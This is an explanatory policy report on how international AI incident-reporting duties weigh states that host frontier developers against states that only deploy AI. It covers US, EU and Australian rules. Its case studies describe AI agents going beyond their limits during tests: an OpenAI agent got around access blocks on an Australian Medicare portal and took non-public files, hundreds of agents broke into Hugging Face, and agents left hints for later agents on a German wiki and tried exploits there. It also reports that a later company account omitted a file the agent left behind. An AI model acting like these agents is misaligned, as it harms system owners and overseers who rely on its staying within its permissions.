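# International AI safety information-sharing duties: how they weigh states that host frontier developers against states that only deploy AI

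## Who holds the information and who bears the risk

International AI safety information-sharing duties are the rules and agreements that determine who must tell a government about the risks and failures of advanced AI models, how soon, and whether that government must tell anyone else. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. The two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind such systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). People use the models almost everywhere, so a failure can cause harm far from the engineers who understand it. Most of the duties now in force come from national or regional law and require reports to an authority in the same country or region.

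### Host, deploying and affected states

A host state is one where a frontier developer, a company that trains frontier models, has its headquarters. Its government can regulate the models where the company makes them. A deploying state is one whose people, firms and agencies use frontier models but which hosts no frontier developer. An affected state is any state where an incident does or could do harm, whether or not that state has deployed a model. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to target roughly thirty organisations. The attackers could choose targets whether or not they were Anthropic customers.

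Authors disagree about which states count as hosts. Woodward and Rogoyski count two "producer" states, the United States and China, and call everyone else "dependent" to varying degrees. Chatham House, the London policy institute, also lists only those two as AI superpowers and puts the UK, France, Canada and the EU among the middle powers. In *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), the Brussels think tank CERRE groups the UK and Canada with Japan and Singapore as states facing private power largely in foreign hands, but concedes that the group is not homogenous. The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, also uses the term "middle powers" and groups Britain with France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

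*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact test of which states host frontier developers. Under this test, a jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Californian law. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fall below the threshold on outside estimates, so both countries are boundary cases. Mistral still promotes itself as a frontier company, as Chatham House notes, and one large training run could make France a host state. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) instead divides the world into a well-resourced Global North, which includes Britain, France and Canada, and a Global Majority that loses its researchers to richer countries.

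The UK is the hardest state to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent, and Schwab and colleagues count the UK among the states without a frontier developer. Yet the government's AI Security Institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, and Kendall told reporters that many other countries wanted to learn from its work. The UK therefore sees evidence that most deploying states never see. The EU has a different kind of leverage because its market is large enough that foreign developers accept its rules. Who must tell whom depends on whether a government can compel the developer at the point where it trains the model. By that test, only the United States and China are clearly hosts today, and the UK, France, Canada and the EU are deploying states with unusual advantages.

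### What there is to tell, and how

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that often go under one name. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority after an event has crossed a defined threshold, and the law usually requires it. Information sharing is a continuing, mostly voluntary exchange between several parties about what might go wrong. Incident response means containing and repairing a failure while it unfolds, which falls mainly to the developer's own engineers, lawyers and security staff. A government can have one of these without the others. For example, it may take part in regular exchanges about testing methods but receive no notice on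 the day a model breaks into one of its ministries.

The information includes training plans, which show what sort of model is coming, and test results, which show what a finished model can do and how well its safeguards hold. It also includes vulnerabilities, which are exploitable flaws such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards). Incidents are events in which a system causes harm or acts without authorisation, and near misses are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Developers start with nearly all of this information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they know what data went into training, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, while policymakers often do not.

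Near misses deserve more attention than they get. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, cites a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If AI resembles medicine here, a system that collects only harmful events leaves out most of the evidence. But there is no agreement on whether a near miss counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes near harm, while the definitions used by the OECD and the EU's AI Act are based on harm that has happened. It found no widely adopted system for monitoring near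 misses in AI.

The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels, arguing that broad mandatory triggers make serious reports harder to spot and discourage candour. This position suits its members, which are the companies that a mandatory duty would bind, but it has some support. Wei and Heim also found that near-miss systems in other industries tend to be voluntary, and they found agreement in the literature that those who report their own near misses should not be punished.

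### The path of a warning

A warning usually starts with the developer, which holds the logs, but it may never be raised. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A harder problem is that the developer and the affected government may each see only part of an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran ten incidents through a set of criteria for alerting other countries. They identified cases where the developer sees the trigger, such as a model helping with a chemical weapon or a thief copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), but does not see the harm, which happens on someone else's premises. The affected government may see the damage but be unable to tell that a model was involved.

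The developer then has to decide that a government should know. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy half marks on this point because of its vague wording. Under that policy, if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities", subject to confidentiality. This wording does not mention foreign governments. A statutory duty narrows the company's discretion, but Gomez and colleagues found that under both the EU's AI Act and California's law the duty arises, in most cases, only once harm has occurred, so a company can often lawfully withhold a warning while the harm is still avoidable.

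When a host authority receives a report, passing it to another state is a separate decision, and few governments have a routine for it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. It found that 14 had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and standards work. Only 7 had such arrangements for notifying others of risks across borders and holding joint exercises, and only 6 for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. These counts suggest that governments find it easier to join international bodies than to commit to warning each other, though the sample is small and a review of public documents will miss confidential channels between allies.

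In June 2026, a warning to a host government, the United States, led to users in other countries losing access to AI models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* relays press reports that a US company told senior American officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries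 lost access without warning. Two weeks later the US government allowed Anthropic to restore one of the two models, Mythos 5, to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

Even a warning that reaches the state that needs it may not reach anyone who can act on it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents intruded into an Australian government portal in June and that OpenAI sent notice of this to a general mailbox in September. In other states, the ability to assess a warning may be a bigger problem than where it is sent. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, describe regulators in Asia who cannot evaluate a frontier model and would have trouble judging a technical alert about one. Only around 40 per cent of countries in the World Internet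 Conference's sample had stable arrangements for responding to an incident and reviewing it afterwards.

### Why host states hold back

A host government that withholds a warning may be acting responsibly. A description of a working jailbreak also shows how to carry it out, and until the developer fixes the vulnerability, each additional reader makes it more likely that an attacker will learn of it. Wei and Heim contrast this with safety hazards, which people must share information about in order to learn from them. Disclosure may remain dangerous for a long time because, as they add, a model's unsafe behaviour is probabilistic and therefore harder to fix than a bug in ordinary software.

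Trade secrets also complicate sharing, because detailed test results and descriptions of safeguards reveal how a company builds its models. The Frontier Model Forum had to set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law before its six members could exchange such material, and its agreement limits recipients to nine permitted uses. An exchange among dozens of governments would need more extensive arrangements than six firms in one industry did.

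States that host frontier developers also have their own interest in keeping their lead. Chatham House observes that the United States treats technological leadership as essential to its national security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a possible partnership between Washington, its allies and the developers, and describes the fear that adversaries would steal or sabotage the systems and the technical insights behind them. A report that explains why a safeguard failed may contain such an insight.

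The least obvious interest is in keeping companies willing to share information. Sharing depends on trust, and the Forum warns that firms will limit what they disclose if it exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or competitors. Whether or not that warning is self-interested, it has support outside the industry. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that without legal protection, actors may have strong reasons to suppress information. Aviation shows what protection can achieve. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected more than two million reports from aviation staff since 1975. Names are removed, and the reports are not used in enforcement, with certain exceptions. But an American railway scheme modelled on it attracted only 23 of 800 companies, so the design does not guarantee participation. A host authority that forwards reports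 abroad also cannot promise how a foreign prosecutor will use them.

These reasons apply strongly to exploit code and the inner workings of a model, but only weakly to the fact that an incident has happened, where it happened, and what the victim should switch off. The workshop participants favoured a similar split, with general findings shared widely and sensitive detail shared only with trusted technical bodies.

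### What deploying states want

The value of a warning depends mostly on how early it arrives. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate that a full attempt by an AI model at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65, and they suggest that models may now be finding software flaws faster than organisations can repair them. They add that the campaigns observed so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A ministry warned in time can therefore do something useful even if it has no laboratory or expert on language models.

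Deploying states also want evidence for decisions they must make themselves, such as whether to let a model into hospitals, what to demand in a contract, and when to suspend a service. A host regulator's idea of acceptable risk reflects its own population and industry. Company statements are a poor substitute for this evidence. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some announcements about dangerous new capabilities serve to attract attention and capital, and a government without the test results cannot tell which announcements describe real dangers.

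Developing countries object to their lack of standing in decisions about AI, apart from any practical harm it causes them. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reported that 128 delegations spoke about AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The Congolese foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries being "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". The complaint also has a practical side, because a state that relies on Washington to decide what merits a warning depends on a president who has dismissed AI risks as a "hoax", although his own Commerce Department took drastic action on one in June.

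Schwab and colleagues observe that much of these governments' AI policy aims at a fair share of the benefits, through computing power, skills and models that work in local languages. For many of them, risk is a secondary concern. The potential gains are large enough to explain this. The International Monetary Fund said in July that AI could, under the right circumstances, add about 4 per cent to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade. The June directive showed that a host can withdraw a model from its allies overnight. This links the two concerns, because a right to hear about failures is less useful to a state that has no assurance of keeping the service.

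### An illustration, and three remedies

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that sharing a warning would prevent 100 units of harm, 15 in the host state and 85 elsewhere. Sharing would also set the host back 20 units, counting the chance of a leak, some loss of its lead, and companies becoming less forthcoming. A host that considers only itself would stay silent because sharing would leave it 5 units worse off, even though the world as a whole would gain 80.

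The same failure occurs at any cost between 15 and 100. Below 15 the host shares voluntarily, and above 100 withholding the information is better overall. A little goodwill would change the outcome. If the host gives each unit of foreign harm a weight *w* relative to harm to its own citizens, it shares when 15 + 85*w* exceeds 20, that is, when *w* is greater than about 0.06. This low threshold may help to explain why governments warn close allies and leave out the rest.

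This version is favorable to the host, however, because it assumes that the host can protect its own people only by telling everyone. Often the host can secure the 15 units by privately warning domestic power companies and banks. It would then lose 20 units by telling other states and gain nothing, so it would share the warning only if it gave foreign harm a weight above 20/85, or about 0.24. The rest of the world would still gain 85 from the wider warning, a net gain of 65 after subtracting the host's loss.

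One remedy is to reduce the host's losses from sharing. In the first version, these have to fall from 20 to below 15, and removing exploit details or giving reporting companies legal protection might plausibly achieve that. This remedy helps much less where the host can fix things quietly at home, because a purely self-interested host then gains nothing from sharing, and even a small loss would deter it.

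Another option is to give the host something in return, worth more than 5 units in the first version and more than 20 in the second. The other states stand to gain 85, so together they could give that much and still benefit. They can offer reports of harm on their own territory that neither the developer nor the host can see, testing by bodies like the British institute, and access to their markets. But the 85 units are spread across many countries. A state that stands to gain 2 will not give up 20, and each would rather its neighbours contributed. Such bargains favour large markets and states that negotiate as a group.

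The remaining remedy is to require the developer to tell the affected state directly, which takes the decision away from the host. The host may still bear part of the burden of disclosure, and so may resist. The Commerce Department has already treated access to a model as an export, and a government that takes this view could try to control technical warnings as well. Enforcing a direct duty also requires some power over the company, and Schwab and colleagues describe deploying states as governing models made by firms they can neither license nor tax. Heavy fines might discourage a firm from looking closely for problems. The developer also has to know whom to tell, which is easy enough after a break-in at an identifiable government system but not obvious when a jailbreak works anywhere.

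## An OpenAI agent in an Australian government system: a state with no right to be told

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent intruded into an Australian government portal. OpenAI could easily tell whom to warn, but Australia, which hosts no frontier developer, had no law requiring the company to warn it. OpenAI emailed a warning almost twelve weeks later, to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The government has since promised legislation that includes a reporting duty.

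### From the intrusion to the announcement

The agency Services Australia runs the portal, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures from Australia's universal health insurance scheme. An experimental OpenAI model that was researching public spending on medicines got around the portal's access blocks and obtained both public and non-public files, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the model reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct implications minor.

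The intrusion took place between four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released through parliament on 23 November. Albanese and most reports give the date as 18 June because it was still 18 June in the United States. The documents rule out 18 July, which has also circulated.

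The table below follows that timeline and adds two events from other reports. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, gives the date OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives the date Services Australia first contacted OpenAI.

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the intrusion |
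|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 1 September | Altman meets Marles and does not mention it | 74 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia inbox | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber security | 88 |
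| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the intrusion | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the intrusion, measured in a single time zone. The usual figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. For up to 54 of the 83 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It found out by reviewing billions of training and test runs, which it began doing after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. At least another 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record of the incident and its email. A legal deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident could have shortened only this second period. To shorten the first, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more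 closely while they ran.

OpenAI says it waited 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, Bot Mutiny reports. Wanting a complete account is reasonable, since an early notice may be wrong about which systems an agent entered or what it took. But the flaw was still there when Services Australia tested for it in mid-September, so anyone else who found it could have used it in the meantime. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, has said that AI has cut the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is right, a month was far too long to wait, and so was the day and a half that the email sat unread.

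The government itself took 14 days after the email to tell the public. Staff read the email on a Friday afternoon and began checking its claims on the Monday. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard no earlier. OpenAI had offered in the email to brief the agency and supply evidence, but the agency did not contact the company for 12 days. Some of the delay in telling the public was justified, because repairs were under way by 14 September and announcing an unrepaired flaw invites attacks. Telling the prime minister's office or the AI Safety Institute carried no such risk. The messages also show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

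### A vulnerability notice for an intrusion

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) helps explain the choice of inbox. The policy covers flaws that OpenAI discovers in other organisations' software. A security engineer reviews each finding, and the company then reports it privately to the software's owner, generally through whatever channel the owner provides. This procedure would probably produce an email about a "security vulnerability" to the address that Services Australia keeps for outside reports. OpenAI does not commit to a strict timetable for publication, reserves the right to depart from the policy, and states that the policy confers no rights on anyone.

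This procedure suits a researcher who has noticed a weakness in a system but not used it. OpenAI's agent had used the weakness, so Services Australia also needed to know what the agent had taken or changed and how far the company's investigation had got. The five-paragraph email covered much of this. It also mentioned a small test file that the agent had left on the server, which OpenAI's later published account omitted, according to Novaknown. The email's content was better than the channel OpenAI chose, and OpenAI's policy left other channels open. In some circumstances, the policy allows the company to inform official bodies outside the United States that handle vulnerability reports. The Australian Signals Directorate runs such a body, but it heard about the incident from Services Australia, not OpenAI.

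On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by its models that nobody intended or authorised. The agency had confirmed the flaw the day before, and the public did not learn of it until 24 September. Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* describes a process for employees to flag cases, investigations by safety teams, and a system for deciding which cases to make public. Complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, go to a "Large Investigation" track. The article mentions no deadline for telling the third party.

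Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, made that commitment three weeks later, when he flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports his evidence that the company would now notify relevant parties of breaches immediately and update them regularly. OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches and would add monitoring during training. Kwon's promise covers both the slow detection and the slow notice, but it is voluntary, and an affected government has no obvious remedy if OpenAI breaks it.

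### Why no law required notice

Australia already requires operators of certain critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, as CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* notes. The developer of an agent that breaks in has no matching duty. The operator's duty also helps little when the operator has not noticed the intrusion, and Services Australia learned of this one from OpenAI.

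A general AI law might have filled the gap, but the government decided against one in its National AI Plan of December 2025. It dropped earlier proposals for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and relied instead on existing privacy, consumer and workplace law. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that the new AI Safety Institute received A$30 million and an advisory role without statutory powers. The guardrails might not have helped, because the agent was an unreleased model in an internal test. Albanese changed course in July 2026 and promised national AI standards, two months before anyone in Canberra knew about the portal.

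American law gave Australia no right to be told either. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer from September 2026, no federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Listed companies must tell investors about cyber incidents that matter to their finances. State laws require notice when certain personal data leak, but as far as anyone knows, the Medicare files contained no personal records. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold in the state's AI incident reporting law, although OpenAI did notify EU authorities of that break-in.

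OpenAI and Anthropic accept this reading of the law. Both told the Australian parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify and would welcome a law requiring them to, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says more generally that companies decide how, when and what to report after such an event.

Whether the intrusion itself broke Australian law is less certain. HeadTopics states flatly that it did not, but no court has considered the point. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked him about it. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution.

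The United States also had an incident to deal with that autumn. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that an Anthropic model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. Anthropic reported this to the government itself and made it public in October. The White House's new AI task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and within days it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. The US government had no general statute to rely on either, and some of the applications were five months old by the time the public heard of them. But a host government can tell the companies in its territory what it expects of them and start setting up a reporting process within a week, while Australia will have to pass a law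 first.

### The rapid review and the planned law

On the day Albanese announced the intrusion, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ordered a rapid review of how the government handles cyber incidents involving AI. The department's *Terms of Reference* asked for recommendations on what AI firms must report, at what threshold and to whom, and on whether existing offences and penalties deter such incidents. It also asked about the government's own escalation pathways, through which news of the intrusion had taken nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The department linked the review to Australia's work on "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting", which suggests officials did not expect a national law to be enough.

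The government published 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering matters such as misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Ministers went further when they presented it, saying that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. But accepting the recommendation created no duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes points out. The bill is due in parliament in 2027.

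The reference to misaligned behaviour could matter more than the deadline. Most existing duties begin only once harm has occurred, but a duty to report misaligned behaviour could also cover near misses. Read literally, it could even cover every time a model being tested in California ignores an instruction, which would produce more reports than a small regulator could handle. The recommendation sets no threshold for reporting, and the law's usefulness will depend largely on the one parliament chooses.

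Reporting is one of six obligations the government is considering for AI companies. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists the others as keeping safety controls in place throughout development and deployment, managing serious risks, allowing independent assessments of models, publishing safety frameworks, and responding to changes in the standards. A new AI safety regulator would enforce them. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse independent checks or do not notify the government quickly, and the AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments. The review also suggests criminal penalties for the worst regulatory breaches and a new "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their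 models from causing harm.

Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, HeadTopics reports, but the government has not said how much and has not set the reporting period. Albanese has said that the national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, will set out a proper way to notify the government.

Other recommendations address the government's own weaknesses, calling for better baseline defences, AI training for staff and fewer systems that outsiders can reach over the internet. Marles said that the full report praises Australia's existing protections and ranks its cyber agencies among the best in the world. Nobody outside government can check this, because the government has not published the report, and Albanese has suggested that national security is the reason. Australia, a deploying state, has thus withheld sensitive findings about its own systems on much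 the same grounds as host states do, and other governments that run similar portals have only the 18 recommendations to work from.

### Enforcing a duty against a company abroad

Australia can enforce a reporting duty only if it can find out about incidents that companies don't report. It might never have learned of the June intrusion if OpenAI had not disclosed it. Outside researchers have since identified other incidents that they link to OpenAI agents, so a company that stays silent runs some risk of exposure, though probably a modest one.

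The proposed offence of failing to prevent harm could discourage companies from reporting intrusions unless those that report promptly receive generous protection. Suppose, for illustration, that a company faces a penalty of 10 for an intrusion and a further 10 for failing to report it, and that the government has a one-in-four chance of discovering an unreported intrusion. Silence then costs the company 5 on average, while reporting costs it 10. To make reporting cheaper, parliament would have to raise the extra penalty for silence above 30 or cut the penalty for companies that report promptly to below 5. The company's reputation could also suffer, whether it reports the intrusion or the government discovers it. It would be sensible to settle the offence and the protection for prompt reporting together.

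The planned independent assessments might not catch an incident like this one. The agent was an internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It was not for sale to Australian customers, so a regulator that examines only what companies sell in Australia would never have seen it. The Standard reports that Albanese also wants the regulator to oversee security controls during development. For a model trained abroad, that oversight depends on the developer's cooperation.

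For now the developers say they will cooperate. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting in Australia and elsewhere, and described the breaches as accidental and "not super sophisticated". Altman admitted to Albanese that the company had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. This support is useful but commits the companies to little, since they gave it before the government had proposed a deadline, a threshold or a penalty.

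The opposition has pressed OpenAI on how seriously it took the warning. Aaron Violi, the Liberal technology spokesman, asked Kwon at the hearing whether staff had used AI to write the email. Kwon said he did not think so but would check. According to Antena 3, the Guardian later reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the text and that people had reviewed the final version. Parliament obtained the internal timeline only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents. Parliamentary questions can reveal a good deal after the event, though Altman declined to appear.

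In the longer term, the government hopes to gain more power over developers by bringing their work to Australia. It is encouraging them to train models there, which it believes would give it greater "access and influence", and the review recommends attracting their research and safety work too. A company with data centres and staff in the country has more to lose from defying a regulator, and Australia would acquire some of the powers of a host state. But the companies can build elsewhere. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* warns that threatening executives with prison could deter them, and the government has already refused OpenAI and Anthropic the copyright exemptions they wanted for training. Many Australians also oppose the data centres, and protests against new ones are widespread.

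## The EU's reporting duty: a large market obliges foreign developers

The EU hosts no frontier developer by the computing test that Schwab and colleagues apply. Yet since August 2025 its AI Act has obliged the companies that sell the most capable models in Europe to report serious incidents to Brussels. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China can enforce its mandate against domestic companies, while the EU has to enforce its own mostly against American ones. The EU's leverage over them is access to its market, which Christoph (2026) puts at 450 million consumers in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*.

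The law lets the EU enforce a reporting deadline and threaten fines. Australia could do neither when OpenAI's agent entered its Medicare portal. The law does not require anyone to pass reports on to Australia.

### Which models and which events

The duty covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, though it may argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, for instance if they have a very large number of users. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before putting a model on the European market, which gives the Commission a local contact.

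Article 55(1)(c) then requires the developer to track, document and report, "without undue delay", relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The developer reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, sets out the wording.

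Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

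DLA Piper criticizes the Act for leaving many of these terms vague or undefined. The definition also fits AI agents badly. It excludes near misses, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers and copies files has caused a serious incident only if one of the four harms follows.

### Deadlines and contents of a report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the number of days. The Code is voluntary, and the Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance with the Act. Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident.

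| What the incident led to | First report due within | Harm listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | No |
| Death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

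The five-day category includes break-ins, but only for companies that follow the Code. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the deadlines. Meta did not sign, but it still has to report under Article 55, since companies may show compliance by other methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Meta has no fixed deadline, so the AI Office, and eventually the EU's courts, would decide how long is too long.

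A first report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the developer doesn't yet know some of this, it notes what is missing and reports the rest. It sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit. Under the Code, an unfinished investigation would not have excused OpenAI's delay in warning Services Australia.

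The full account adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns found in monitoring, which can include data on near misses. The AI Office therefore learns of near misses mainly as background to an event that has already done harm.

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm act legal wonders whether that will hold in practice. The firm also finds it odd that the template has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Signatories must keep their records for at least five years. Preserving evidence in the first place is more demanding, because logs get lost or overwritten and a company has to save them before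 it knows that an incident has occurred.

### The postponed duty for high-risk systems

A separate duty in Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sifts job applications or helps run a power grid, to report serious incidents to national authorities (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). In January 2026, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz still expected the guidelines for this duty to take effect in August (*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*).

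Since then the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so in practice it is delayed too. Until those rules apply, of the two duties, only Article 55 can produce reports.

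The draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes the Article 55 duty from its scope, but it interprets a definition that both articles share. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission would count an infringement of fundamental rights only if it is significant and on a large scale. If the AI Office reads Article 55 the same way, an agent that looks at a few people's files would not trigger a report on that ground.

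### Three OpenAI incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had carried out the break-in during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) puts the number of agents at more than 700.

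OpenAI told the European Commission about an incident before it told the public. Anthropic did the same about three companies that its Claude models had hacked during testing, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which relays Reuters. The article calls these briefings voluntary, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later told reporters in Lisbon that companies always have to report an incident and that both had done so. The difference matters because a company that believes reporting is voluntary may not report the next incident.

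The German wiki case is harder to classify. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a little-used German site for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports that four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents and found that some agents had tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

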